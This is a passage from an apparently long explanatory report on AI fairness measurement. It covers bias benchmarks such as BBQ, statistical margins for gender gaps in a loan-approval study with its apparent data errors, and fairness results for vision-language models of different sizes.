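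The most extreme case was SmolLM2 1.7B under one of the compression methods. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 43.3% to 42.9%, but its rate of biased answers fell by 15 points and its over-abstention rose by 16. In one question, a truck driver pays with a food-assistance card and another uses a black Amex card, and the model has to say who has an exclusive credit card. The original model named the wrong driver, in line with a stereotype. The compressed model answered "Can't be determined", although the text gives the answer.

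The count of 20 in 26 compares compressed and uncompressed models of the same size, so it is evidence about abstention and not about parameter count. It would be more informative alongside the matching count for the other 24 versions, which Paxton and colleagues do not state. The effect of compression also often depended on the prompt, and the rate of biased answers moved in the same direction under all five prompts in only 14 of the 50 versions.

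Paxton and colleagues also took the questions that a model had answered with "unknown", removed that option and made the model choose between the remaining two. The models showed clear preferences, especially on questions about race and social class, and these were similar under both prompts. The larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tended more often to choose against the stereotype when the question was negative and with it when the question was not.

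In BBQ, the answer against the stereotype on one question and the stereotyped answer on the opposite question are the same person. In one item about a slim and an overweight patient, "the slim one" goes against the stereotype when the question is who has unhealthy habits, and matches it when the question is who has healthy habits. A model that picks the slim patient both times has a consistent preference between the two groups, which its "unknown" answers had hidden.

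### Vacuous neutrality

Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, call this kind of failure vacuous neutrality. A model is vacuously neutral if its bias score is low only because it guesses, abstains indiscriminately, keeps choosing one option or relies on some other shortcut. To detect this, they put nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 5 billion parameters through four tests in turn, mainly on BBQ.

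| Test | What it measures | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The BBQ bias score | All nine |
| Utility | F1 score on the questions | LLaMA 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Phi-3.5-mini, Phi-4-mini |
| Ambiguity | Whether the model answers "unknown" about as often as it should, and otherwise names the two groups about equally often | Phi-3.5-mini, Phi-4-mini |
| Position | Whether it chooses options A, B and C about as often as each is correct | Phi-3.5-mini, Phi-4-mini |

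All nine models scored within about 15% of zero on the first test, on a scale from −100% to +100%, so an auditor who used only this test would have approved them all. Five then failed because they were bad at the task. The Qwen2.5 models had the bias scores closest to zero, but their F1 was only about 16% on the ambiguous questions and little higher on the others.

The position test explains why. It compares the share of answers at each position, P, with the share of correct answers there, Q:

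score = 1 − [sum over A, B and C of P × log(P ÷ Q)] ÷ log 3

Qwen2.5-3B scored about 0.1 or less, where 1 is a perfect match, because it almost always chose option A. Among questions that combined race and gender, it chose A on 15,734 of 15,959. The researchers had shuffled the options, so option A was the stereotyped group, the other group and "unknown" about a third of the time each. The model therefore chose the two groups nearly equally often, even though its choices barely depended on the questions.

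On the disability questions, the shuffling did not balance the answers between the two people. Qwen2.5-3B named the disabled person 1,077 times and the other person 7 times, yet its bias score stayed low. BBQ counts the disabled person as the stereotyped answer only when the question is negative, so if a model names the same person for negative and positive questions alike, the two kinds of answer cancel out in the score.

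LLaMA 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B failed the ambiguity test for a different reason. They answered "unknown" too rarely, and Gemma 3 4B did so only 9% to 27% as often as it should have, depending on the category. Models of this size can still combine low bias with real skill. Phi-3.5-mini had an F1 above 90% on the ambiguous questions, and Phi-4-mini had an F1 above 95% on questions where the text gave the answer.

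Manduru and Domeniconi also trained all nine models on a separate set of common-sense questions, without trying to change their bias. The models then did much better on BBQ questions whose answer was in the text and much worse on ambiguous ones. Bias scores rose as high as about 20% in the models below 2 billion parameters, while the larger models stayed within 10%. In the smallest models, bias became more visible as performance on answerable questions improved, which also happened when Tenorio's team added examples to the Gemma prompts.

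### What to report beside a gap

Any reported gap should be accompanied by each group's true positive rate, since equal rates can be high or low. Readers can also use these rates, with the number of qualified people in each group, to work out how large the gap could have been.

The share of qualified applicants approved in each group doesn't show whether a model judges well, because both shares are 100% whether it approves everyone or judges everyone correctly. The two cases differ in the share of all applicants approved in each group. If that is also 100% and some applicants are unqualified, the model is approving people it should reject.

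The third figure is each group's abstention rate, or how often the model gives no decision or an unusable one. Suppose a model makes no decision on 5 of 100 qualified men and 50 of 100 qualified women, and approves 80% of the rest in both groups. If the analyst drops the undecided cases, as researchers often do with answers they can't parse, the measured gap is zero, even though the model approved 76 of the men and only 40 of the women.

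## Could the differences between sizes be chance or bad data?

Chance could account for all of the differences between sizes in the loan study. The American test set contains only about 15 qualified women, so changing the decision for one of them moves the gap by nearly 7 percentage points. The data also have problems that a larger sample would not fix. The German file does not reliably record who is a woman, and the file labeled American may not contain American data.

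### How far chance can move a gap

If a different fifth of the applicants had landed in the test set, the same model would have shown a different gap. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation:

standard error = √[T₁(1 − T₁) ÷ n₁ + T₂(1 − T₂) ÷ n₂]

Here T₁ and T₂ are the true positive rates of men and women, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of qualified men and women in the test set. The smaller group contributes most of the error, so adding more men to a test with few women reduces it very little.

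The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. If a model treats men and women alike, its measured gap will fall within this margin in about 95 of 100 test sets.

Azime and colleagues don't report how many women they tested. But Liu (2020), in *Exploratory Data Analysis on Loan Training Dataset*, broke down what appears to be the same 614-record American file by sex and outcome. It has 112 women (75 approved, 37 refused), 489 men (339 approved, 150 refused) and 13 people whose sex is missing. *Societal biases reinforcement through machine learning* (2020) used what looks like a cleaned version and counted 113 women among 597 applicants.

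A fifth of the file therefore contains about 15 qualified women and 68 qualified men. If a model approves 80% of each group, the standard error is

√[(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 68 + (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 15] = √(0.0024 + 0.0107) = 0.114

and the margin is 0.22. The widest American gap of any LLaMA or Gemma model was 0.17, for the tuned 27B Gemma. That is two or three women out of 15.

The tuned 9B Gemma had a gap of 0.13, so the two sizes differ by 0.04. That is less than the 0.07 change that one of the 15 women would make if all her decisions changed. Smaller differences are possible because the study averages over three prompts, which gives 45 decisions about the women, and changing two of those decisions would shift the gap by about 0.04. Averaging evens out the effect of the prompts' wording, but not the effect of chance on which 15 women were in the test set.

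### The swapped dataset sizes

These margins depend on the American file having 614 records. The study's summary table gives 1,451, but it appears to have swapped the American and Ghanaian rows. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, confirms the swap, listing 614 rows for the American file and about 1,450 for the Ghanaian one. The page belongs to an account that Hugging Face identifies as Azime's.

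With the correct number of American records, chance could explain the widest gap, 0.17. Because of the swap, a reader who relied on the summary table could conclude that the gap was too wide for chance. If the American test set had 1,451 records in the same proportions, it would include about 35 qualified women and 160 qualified men, and the margin would be 0.15. For Ghana, the correct margins are about a third narrower than the summary table implies.

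For Germany, a sample of 100 training records on Hugging Face has 34 people labelled female and 66 labelled male. Of these, 19 women and 52 men are good credit risks, so the 200 test records should include roughly 38 qualified women and 104 qualified men. There is no such breakdown for Ghana, so the table below assumes that all 290 test applicants are qualified and half are women, which is a best case that can't be true. All the margins assume that the model approves 80% of each group.

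| Data | Qualified women | Qualified men | 95% margin | Widest gap of any LLaMA or Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Germany | 38 | 104 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Ghana, best case | 145 | 145 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Every gap is within its margin of error. Chance alone would produce gaps about as wide as Gemma's on the American data. On test sets this small, a model that approved men and women at the same underlying rate of 80% would show an average gap of 9 points, regardless of which sex it favored, compared with 12 points for the four Gemma models.

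The margins depend on the approval rates, which the study doesn't report. At 50% the American margin is 0.28, and at 95% it is 0.12. The formula is also rough for groups this small, and it fails when a model approves everyone, because the standard error is then zero even though the true rate is still uncertain. A model that approves all 15 women in a test could still have a true approval rate as low as 82%, since at that rate it would approve all 15 about 5% of the time.

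The margins don't prove that Gemma's American gap is an accident either, because a gap inside the margin can still be unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose a model rejected only two of the 83 qualified applicants, and both were women. The gap would be 0.13, well inside the margin of 0.22. But if the rejections had nothing to do with sex, both applicants would be women only 3% of the time (15/83 × 14/82). We could tell whether this happened with the tuned Gemmas if we had each group's true positive rate.

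### A random model with very wide gaps

The study's random-guess model does not use the application, so its gap should differ from zero only by chance. The gap was −0.03 in Ghana, but +0.35 in the United States and +0.38 in Germany. The researchers used a fixed seed, which makes the computer produce the same "random" numbers on every run, so each figure probably comes from a single set of guesses.

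If the model approved people at random, each with a 50% chance, both true positive rates would average 0.5. For the United States, the gap between them would then have a standard error of 0.14. A gap of 0.35 is about 2.5 times that, and random approval would produce one at least as wide in about one set of guesses in 70.

The gap of 0.38 for Germany is four times the standard error of 0.095. Guessing by coin flip would produce a gap this large in fewer than one set of guesses in 10,000. A biased coin would produce one even less often, because the standard error is greatest when the probability of heads is 50%. A gap of 0.38 would be within the ordinary range of chance only if the test set had about 9 qualified women and 25 qualified men, a quarter of the likely numbers.

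So something other than chance probably affected the German figure. The researchers may have scored the random model on fewer applicants than the others, or the table may contain a typing error. The calculation may also have treated "bad" as the favorable outcome. In that case it compared the applicants who did not repay, and a gap of 0.38 would still come up only about once in 250 sets of guesses. The paper doesn't settle which explanation is right, which matters because a typing error would affect only one number, while a mistake in the code that calculates gaps could affect every model in the study.

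### Are the American outcomes reversed?

The American results have a similar problem. Azime and colleagues report that refusing everyone scored higher than approving everyone. But 69% of the 614 applicants in the file got their loans, so approving everyone should have a weighted F1 of about 0.56 and refusing everyone only about 0.15. An unlucky split could hardly turn a majority that large into a minority among the 123 test applicants. Either Azime and colleagues mixed up the two rules or they reversed the outcomes, coding refused loans as 1 and approved loans as 0.

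The random model's other American figure also suggests a reversal. Overall, the model gave men a favorable answer only 4 points more often than women, but the gap among the supposedly qualified was 35 points. The table shows one set of decisions that would produce both figures under each coding.

| People who got a 1 from the random model | If 1 means an approved loan | If 1 means a refused loan |
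|---|---|---|
| Men whose true outcome is 1 | 42 of 68 | 19 of 30 |
| Women whose true outcome is 1 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 7 |
| Men whose true outcome is 0 | 6 of 30 | 29 of 68 |
| Women whose true outcome is 0 | 6 of 7 | 8 of 15 |

If 1 means an approved loan, coin tosses would have to give a very unusual result. They would have to select 4 of the 15 women who got loans but 6 of the 7 who did not, and do roughly the opposite for men. If 1 means a refused loan, the decisions look like ordinary coin tosses.

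This is an inference from two odd results, and the language models' scores may come from separate code with the right labels. But if their labels were reversed too, the American gaps would have a different meaning. A gap of +0.17 would show that the tuned 27B Gemma turned down a larger share of the refused men than of the refused women, so its mistakes favored women. That gap would be based on about 7 women and 30 men, and its margin of error would grow to 0.33.

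### Who the German applicants were

The German file is a standard test for fairness research, but its sex column is unreliable. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition, reports "severe errors" in the older file's category descriptions. The column combines sex with marital status, and single men have the same code as women who are not single. Nobody can recover an applicant's sex from this column, according to the repository, which cites a 2019 report by Grömping for the details.

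The records on Azime's data page nevertheless have a gender column that lists people as male or female. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025), which shares two authors with the loan study, describes making such a column by merging the combined categories. The older file's documentation labels everyone with the shared code as female, so many of the "women" in the German results may be single men.

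The German gaps can still reveal something about the models, because a model that reacts to the words "sex: female" will treat applicants with that label differently, whatever their actual sex. But the gaps also depend on the rest of the application. If a single man's savings, job and repayment record appear under the label "female", the gap is a poor guide to how the model would treat real women.

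Other features of the file limit what it can show about lending today. The loans date from 1973 to 1975. Everyone in it received credit, so it contains no women whom the bank wrongly turned away. Before publication, someone altered the loan amounts with an unknown formula that preserved only their order. The altered amounts may mislead a language model given no examples, which has to rely on what it learned about money in training, whereas a logistic regression can learn how they relate to repayment from hundreds of past cases.

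The file also contains a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had, because its compilers deliberately oversampled them. This distorts accuracy and approval rates but should not distort the equality-of-opportunity gap, which is calculated only from people who repaid.

Researchers still use the column. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (November 2026) compares single men with everyone else in the German file. If the corrected edition is right, the column cannot separate those groups, because single men share a code with many of the women.

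### Where the "American" file comes from

The American file was practice material for people learning data science. Analytics Vidhya, a training site that ran a contest with it, says the applications came from Dream Housing Finance, which offers home loans in "urban, semi urban, and rural areas". The description gives no country, but "semi-urban" is a standard category in Indian banking, so India is a better guess than the United States.

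It isn't clear whether the applicants were real people. Internshala's *Loan Prediction Hackathon* says the exercise "simulates a real world scenario". A student-style analysis on RPubs describes the records as anonymized real applications but gives no evidence. OpenML's *Loan-Predication* (2022), another copy of the file, describes it as a taste of working with insurance company data.

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the American label. It describes Home Mortgage Disclosure Act records as the only public American data that give applicants' sex for both approved and denied mortgages. If so, no unrelated public file of American home loans should contain the same information.

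As in the Ghanaian records, the outcome in the practice file is whether the company approved the loan, so a "qualified" woman in these results is one the company approved. Azime and colleagues instead describe the outcome as the status of the loan, "e.g., Loan paid or not", and they ask the models whether the applicant is likely to repay.

The totals show little sign that the company treated women differently. It approved 67% of women and 69% of men, and Liu's test found no significant relationship between sex and approval. Credit history mattered much more. Of the 385 approved applicants whose credit history is on file, 378 met the company's guidelines. A lender who used only credit history would approve 98% of these applicants, leaving almost no room for a gap between women and men.

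If the outcomes are coded correctly, the tuned 27B Gemma must have refused at least two or three of the 15 or so approved women in the test set to reach a gap of 0.17. Nearly all of them should have been approved because of their clean credit histories, so the model probably gave weight to something else. It may have used the loan's ID number, which influenced the smaller models. Researchers could measure the ID number's effect by shuffling the numbers among the applicants and calculating the gap again. A large change would mean that the gap depends partly on how the loans were numbered.

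Much larger American datasets are available. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* used 399,354 mortgage applications from New York and Texas in 2017, taken from Home Mortgage Disclosure Act records. These records don't show who repaid. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* linked them to repayment data from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, and obtained data on 9,195 borrowers whose sex was recorded. The linked data still don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

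### Comparing two models on the same people

The margins so far apply to one model's gap. A claim about size compares the gaps of two models, so it needs a margin for the change between them. If each model had been tested on different applicants, that margin would have to include the errors in both gaps. On the American data, with both models approving 80% of each group, the standard error of the change would be √(0.114² + 0.114²) = 0.16, and the margin would be 0.32, or 32 points. Even the largest change in the study, 18 points between the base Gemmas, is well within that.

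But the two models judged the same people, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. If an application is so strong that both models approve it, it has no effect on the change in the gap. Only the people on whom the models disagree matter. For each qualified person, let

d = larger model's decision − smaller model's decision

so that d is +1 if only the larger model approves, −1 if only the smaller one does, and 0 if they agree. Then

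change in the gap = average d among men − average d among women

and its standard error is

√[variance of d among men ÷ n₁ + variance of d among women ÷ n₂]

Suppose the larger model approves five qualified men the smaller one refused, and refuses two the smaller one approved. Among qualified women, one decision changes in each direction. The average d is then 3/68, or 0.044, for men and 0 for women, so the gap rises by 4 points, as it did between the tuned Gemmas. The standard error is about 0.10 and the margin of error 0.20. Pairing makes the comparison much more precise, but the margin is still about five times the change.

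Researchers can get a similar answer without a formula with the bootstrap. They draw 68 men and 15 women at random from the qualified people in the test set, putting each person back before the next draw, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. For each person drawn, they use both models' decisions under all three prompts. They calculate the change in the gap for this new group and repeat the process thousands of times. The range covering the middle 95% of the results shows how uncertain the change is.

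The bootstrap draws its new groups only from the women in the test. If both models approved all 15, every new group would also show 100% approval for women, and the method would wrongly show no uncertainty in their rate. If a model refused one of them, that woman would be missing from 36% of the new groups.

Either method needs each model's individual decisions. The gaps that Azime and colleagues published are averages, so they don't show how often a small and a large model disagreed or which people they disagreed about.

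### Twelve chances to find something

The study allows twelve comparisons between sizes, and even a careful test will sometimes find an effect that isn't there. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of such a false positive in each test. If size had no effect at all and the twelve tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

or nearly one in two. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each comparison then has to meet a standard of about 0.4%, which widens every margin by almost half. The American margin for a single model's gap would go from 0.22 to 0.33.

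The same problem affects anyone who looks through the results for the most striking gap. The eight LLaMA and Gemma models have 24 gaps in the default format alone. The widest of 24 noisy gaps is likely to be wide even if no model is biased, so the 0.17 gap for the tuned 27B Gemma is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the researchers had tested only that model.

A sign test considers all the comparisons together, using only the direction of each change and not its size. The larger model had the narrower gap in five comparisons and the wider gap in four, which is as close to even as nine comparisons can get. The test excludes the three ties. If the directions were decided by nine tosses of a fair coin, the chance of the larger model having the narrower gap at least five times would be exactly one half.

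| Count | Narrower | Wider | Chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality-of-opportunity gap, larger against smaller model | 5 | 4 | 100% |
| The same, without LLaMA's uninformative zeros | 5 | 3 | 73% |
| Statistical parity gap, larger against smaller model | 4 | 1 | 38% |
| Base Gemma only, equality-of-opportunity gap | 3 | 0 | 25% |
| Tuned against base models, American data | 0 | 4 | 13% |

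None of these results is significant at the usual 5% level, including the most uniform result for instruction tuning, which widened the American gap in all four models. The percentages also somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence. The sign test assumes that the comparisons are independent, but the four comparisons in each country use the same applicants, so one unusual group of women could shift several of the results in the same direction.

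The sign test doesn't show that size has no effect either. With nine comparisons, at least eight would have to go the same way to reach the 5% level. If larger models really had the narrower gap 70% of the time, at least eight of nine informative comparisons would show a narrower gap for the larger model only about one time in five. Yet a 70% rate would matter a great deal to a bank choosing between sizes.

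## Do other tests with known right answers show smaller gaps in larger models?

Larger models often show smaller gaps, but not with every step up in size. In the most detailed comparison, which uses photographs, the accuracy gap between groups fell sharply from the 4B to the 12B version of Gemma 3, then rose slightly at 27B. In Llama 3.2, it rose slightly from 11B to 90B. On average, though, larger models in both families did better for whichever group they served worst. Studies of income and housing predictions show other factors that can change a gap, but they don't isolate the effect of size.

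### Five sets of photographs

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) made the photograph comparison in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, which introduces a set of tests named NH-Fair. They tested twelve vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Six of these are Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B, Llama 3.2 at 11B and 90B, and Llama 4 Scout. They gave each model a photo and a question, with no solved examples, and compared its short answer with the photo's recorded label.

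| Dataset | Question | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Does the person have wavy hair? | Men and women |
| UTKFace | Is the person male or female? | White and non-white people |
| FairFace | Which of seven racial or ethnic categories fits the person? | Men and women |
| Facet | Is a face visible? | Men and women |
| Waterbirds | Is this a landbird or a waterbird? | Land and water backgrounds |

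None of these questions is about who gets a loan, but the tests are far larger than the loan study's. Tan and colleagues normally set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing, about 20,000 photos for CelebA and 10,000 for FairFace, so chance can shift the gaps much less.

They report the accuracy gap without its sign, along with worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for whichever group the model serves worse. They also report an equalized-odds score, where higher is better. For a yes-or-no question it is

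score = 100 − ½ × (|TPR gap| + |FPR gap|)

with both gaps in percentage points. The equality-of-opportunity gap is the first of the two, and they don't report it separately. A score of 95 means that the two gaps average 5 points, so the equality-of-opportunity gap could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

The averages over all five datasets are:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.2 11B | Llama 3.2 90B | Llama 4 Scout |
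|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.3 | 73.5 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 61.6 | 72.6 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Accuracy gap | 10.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 5.1 |
| Equalized-odds score | 89.1 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 93.3 |

Accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the equalized-odds score all rise with each increase in model size in both families. On these three measures alone, larger models look fairer. The accuracy gap changes less steadily, but it is still much narrower in the largest model of each family than in the smallest.

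Scout's narrow gap is weak evidence about the effect of size. Scout belongs to a later generation than the other two Llamas, and its mixture-of-experts design means no single parameter count gives its size. Only the 11B and 90B models can be compared within a single Llama generation.

### Leaving out the birds

Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the backgrounds serve as the groups. Tan and colleagues included it because earlier fairness research used it, but they warn that such datasets may be too simple to represent real unfairness. Waterbirds has a large effect on the averages. Gemma's accuracy gap on it was 26.4 points at 4B and 0.4 at 12B, and Llama's was 27.6 at 11B, 28.6 at 90B and 5.8 in Scout.

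The averages over the four datasets of people look different:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.2 11B | Llama 3.2 90B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.3 | 68.8 | 72.1 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 61.4 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 73.7 |
| Accuracy gap | 6.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Equalized-odds score | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 94.3 |

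Without the bird data, the equalized-odds score no longer rises steadily with model size in either family, so its apparent improvement came mostly from that data. Gemma's accuracy gap still falls by more than half between 4B and 27B. The most consistent result in favor of larger models is worst-group accuracy, which still rises with each increase in size, by 9 points across the Gemma models and by 1 point between the two Llama 3.2 models.

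Across the four datasets of people, there are twelve comparisons between neighboring model sizes of the same generation. The gap was narrower in the larger model in eight of them and wider in four. It narrowed on all four datasets between Gemma 4B and 12B. Between Gemma 12B and 27B, it narrowed on two datasets and widened on two, as it did between Llama 11B and 90B. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as eight to four about 39% of the time.

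A narrower gap did not always mean people were better off. The table shows Gemma's accuracy for the lower-scoring and higher-scoring groups from 4B to 27B.

| Dataset | Accuracy gap | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 13.6 → 4.5 | 37.2 → 72.2 | 50.7 → 76.7 |
| UTKFace | 2.2 → 0.9 | 95.4 → 96.9 | 97.6 → 97.7 |
| FairFace | 4.6 → 5.7 | 50.6 → 56.7 | 55.2 → 62.4 |
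| Facet | 5.9 → 1.4 | 62.4 → 57.3 | 68.3 → 58.7 |

On CelebA and UTKFace, the larger model gave better answers for both groups and the gap narrowed. On FairFace, answers also became more accurate for both men and women, but the gap grew. On Facet, the gap almost disappeared because the larger model did worse for both sexes. About two thirds of the Facet photos are labeled "no visible face", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored higher than the 27B Gemma.

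### How two measures can disagree about the same answers

On CelebA, Llama 3.2 90B was less fair than the 11B model by one measure and fairer by another. Its accuracy gap was larger (17.9 points versus 9.6), but its equalized-odds score was better (94.6 versus 86.6).

The two measures can disagree because wavy hair is more common among the women in these photos than among the men. A group's accuracy depends on how many of its members have wavy hair:

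accuracy = wavy share × TPR + (1 − wavy share) × TNR

Here TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of people without wavy hair for whom the model answers "no". Suppose that 45% of women and 15% of men have wavy hair, and that a model has a TPR of 40% and a TNR of 95% for both sexes. It treats them identically in the sense of equalized odds and scores a perfect 100. But its accuracy is

- women: 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.95 = 70%
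- men: 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.95 = 87%

The model misses most wavy hair, and since more women have it, more of the mistakes fall on women.

These invented rates produce accuracies close to those of the 90B Llama, which was right 68.8% of the time for women and 86.7% for men. (The lower figure must be for women, because they appear in 58% of the photos and the model's overall accuracy was 76.2%.) The 11B model was right 78.0% of the time for women and 87.6% for men. So the larger model had the better equalized-odds score even though it was less accurate for both sexes.

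Qwen2.5-VL 32B, another of the twelve models, is a more extreme case. With one wording of the question, it scored 98.6 on equalized odds but got only a third of the photos right and had an accuracy gap of 31 points. It almost certainly labeled nearly everyone wavy-haired. A classifier that gives everyone the same label always satisfies equalized odds, but its accuracy gap equals the difference in how common wavy hair actually is in each group.

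Averaging can also hide gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In *Bias in Bios*, a model picks a person's occupation from 28 options based on an online biography. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 had an overall TPR gap of 6 points between men and women. When the researchers prevented cancellation by squaring the gap in each occupation, averaging the squares and taking the square root, the result was 28.5 points. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) shows why the figures differ so much. Llama 3.1 8B recognized pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones. A hiring tool with the same pattern could have a small overall gap and still overlook women in some jobs and men in others.

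### Wording and family against size

Tan and colleagues also tried two other wordings of the CelebA question on Gemma 3 12B. The original, which asked whether the person was wavy-haired, gave a gap of 1.8 points. "Does this person appear to have wavy hair?" gave a gap of 3.9 points, and an instruction to classify the hair as wavy or non-wavy gave 23.6, even though accuracy rose from 66% to 75%. The gap also changed direction, from slightly worse results for men to much worse results for women.

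With that last wording, the 12B's average gap over the four datasets of people would be 7.9 points instead of 2.5, wider than the 4B's 6.6. Gemma's strongest result in favor of scale therefore depends partly on one sentence in the prompt. This doesn't show that the smaller model is fairer, because the 4B's gap might also have changed if the researchers had reworded its question. On FairFace, the 12B's gap stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points across the different wordings.

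Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to another model family improves fairness much more than moving to a larger size. They recommend that people who care about fairness compare families before paying for scale. The other two families they tested show why size alone is a poor guide:

| Family | Sizes | Accuracy gap, all five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 7B, 13B, 34B | 3.9, 5.7, 7.3 |
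| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B, 32B, 72B | 2.9, 7.7, 3.4 |

But "much more" is an overstatement, because size changed the gap as much as family did. Gemma's gap fell by 8.4 points between 4B and 12B. Among the models of about 30 billion parameters, Qwen 32B had the widest gap and Gemma 27B the narrowest, and they differed by only 4.5 points. However, a buyer could not have predicted whether a larger model would have a wider or narrower gap. In LLaVA the gap widened with each increase in size, and in Qwen it more than doubled and then fell. The largest LLaVA and Qwen models did have slightly better worst-group accuracy than the smallest, as in Gemma and Llama.

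The same researchers ran a more controlled test of size on ResNets, an older kind of image classifier. For each of seven datasets, the five above and two of skin disease, they trained versions with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on the same photos. The deepest version had a wider gap than the shallowest on five of the seven datasets, and the average gap rose from 3.4 to 3.7 points. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between repeated training runs. ResNets aren't language models, but in this test size on its own did not narrow the gap.

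### Income, reoffending and credit

Two 2026 studies test decisions based on written-out records, which are closer to lending. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared language models with conventional methods on census incomes, reoffending and credit-card defaults. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, and added GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking on the census data. They did not test Gemma or Llama, or several sizes of any one family.

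The results below are for models predicting who earned more than $50,000, with no examples in the prompt. The gaps are absolute differences between men and women.

| Model | Accuracy | Equality-of-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 75.0% | 49 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.8% | 18 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 14 points |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4% | 29 points |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 32 points |
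| Conventional models, average of four | 84.9% | 10 points |

The two most accurate language models had wider gaps than GPT-4o-mini, but the conventional models were the most accurate of all and had the narrowest gap. Higher accuracy didn't consistently go with a wider or a narrower gap here.

Li and colleagues infer that scaling up is not enough, because Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the largest model they studied, still did worse than conventional methods that correct for bias. This result is a fair warning to a lender who expects a bigger model to solve the problem, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding parameters, because the models come from different companies.

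Training on the task had a clearer effect. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini further on the full set of census records, the model stayed the same size, but its accuracy rose from 77% to 87% and its gap between men and women fell from 18 points to 5.5. On the reoffending data, though, the same training only reduced its gap between racial groups from 78 points to 62. After the same training, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 12 points on that data and was only 3 points less accurate.

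Li and colleagues also found that results depend on who is in the test. Some earlier studies used equal numbers from each group and outcome, as Tenorio's team did with the small Gemmas. Li and colleagues drew one sample of 512 census records this way and another 512 at random. Averaged over eight ways of reducing bias, the racial gap in true positive rates was 9 points in the balanced test and 17 in the random one, while the gap between men and women stayed at about 9. They attribute the difference to the unrealistic balance of the earlier tests. But a random draw of 512 contains only about a dozen high earners who aren't white, so chance could also have widened the racial gap.

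### Housing for homeless people

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) studied 471 clients of a nonprofit that helps people living on the street. The models predicted the best housing each client would reach by 2021, on a scale from 0 (still on the street) to 3 (permanent supportive housing). The models used basic records, with or without a summary of the outreach workers' notes.

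Each of the four possible outcomes has its own true positive rate. Lee and colleagues measured how far each group's rate was from the overall rate, then reported the average and the largest difference across gender and racial groups.

| Model | Accuracy | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17B" Llama | 33.1% | 2.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 70B Llama | 23.2% | 1.2 points | 11.2 points |
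| "17B" Llama with summaries | 47.0% | 4.4 points | 12.5 points |
| 70B Llama with summaries | 30.8% | 3.9 points | 10.9 points |
| 70B Llama, trained on the task | 70.2% | 7.1 points | 20.9 points |
| 70B Llama, trained, with summaries | 68.6% | 2.1 points | 9.7 points |

Without task training, the 70B model had the smaller average difference both times, but it was also less accurate. Lee and colleagues write that the "17B" model had the lower average with summaries, which contradicts their figures. The untrained models also tended to predict level 2, shelter or transitional housing, for most people, which limits how large a gap can be.

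It isn't certain which model is larger. Lee and colleagues describe both as Llama 3, but Meta released no 17B Llama 3. The "17B" label fits Llama 4, whose models use 17 billion parameters at a time but store over 100 billion. If Lee and colleagues used one of these, their "17B" model stores more parameters than the 70B.

Women had lower true positive rates than men in most of the models, and the gap was largest after training on the task. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the data, which contained about four men for every woman. Adding summaries to the trained 70B model reduced the average gap from 7.1 to 2.1 points with almost no loss of accuracy. But the test group was 15% of the clients, or about 70 people. About 14 of them would have been women, spread over four outcomes, so a few individuals could account for much of the change.

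### Medicine, jobs and harmful text

The earlier *HALF* tests also compared Llama models at 1B, 3B and 8B. Higher scores are better. The score combines several kinds of fairness test, so it doesn't measure only the gap in error rates.

| Seriousness of the possible harm | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, such as medical and legal tasks | 45.7 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| Moderate, such as recommendations and translation | 37.7 | 46.3 | 26.7 |
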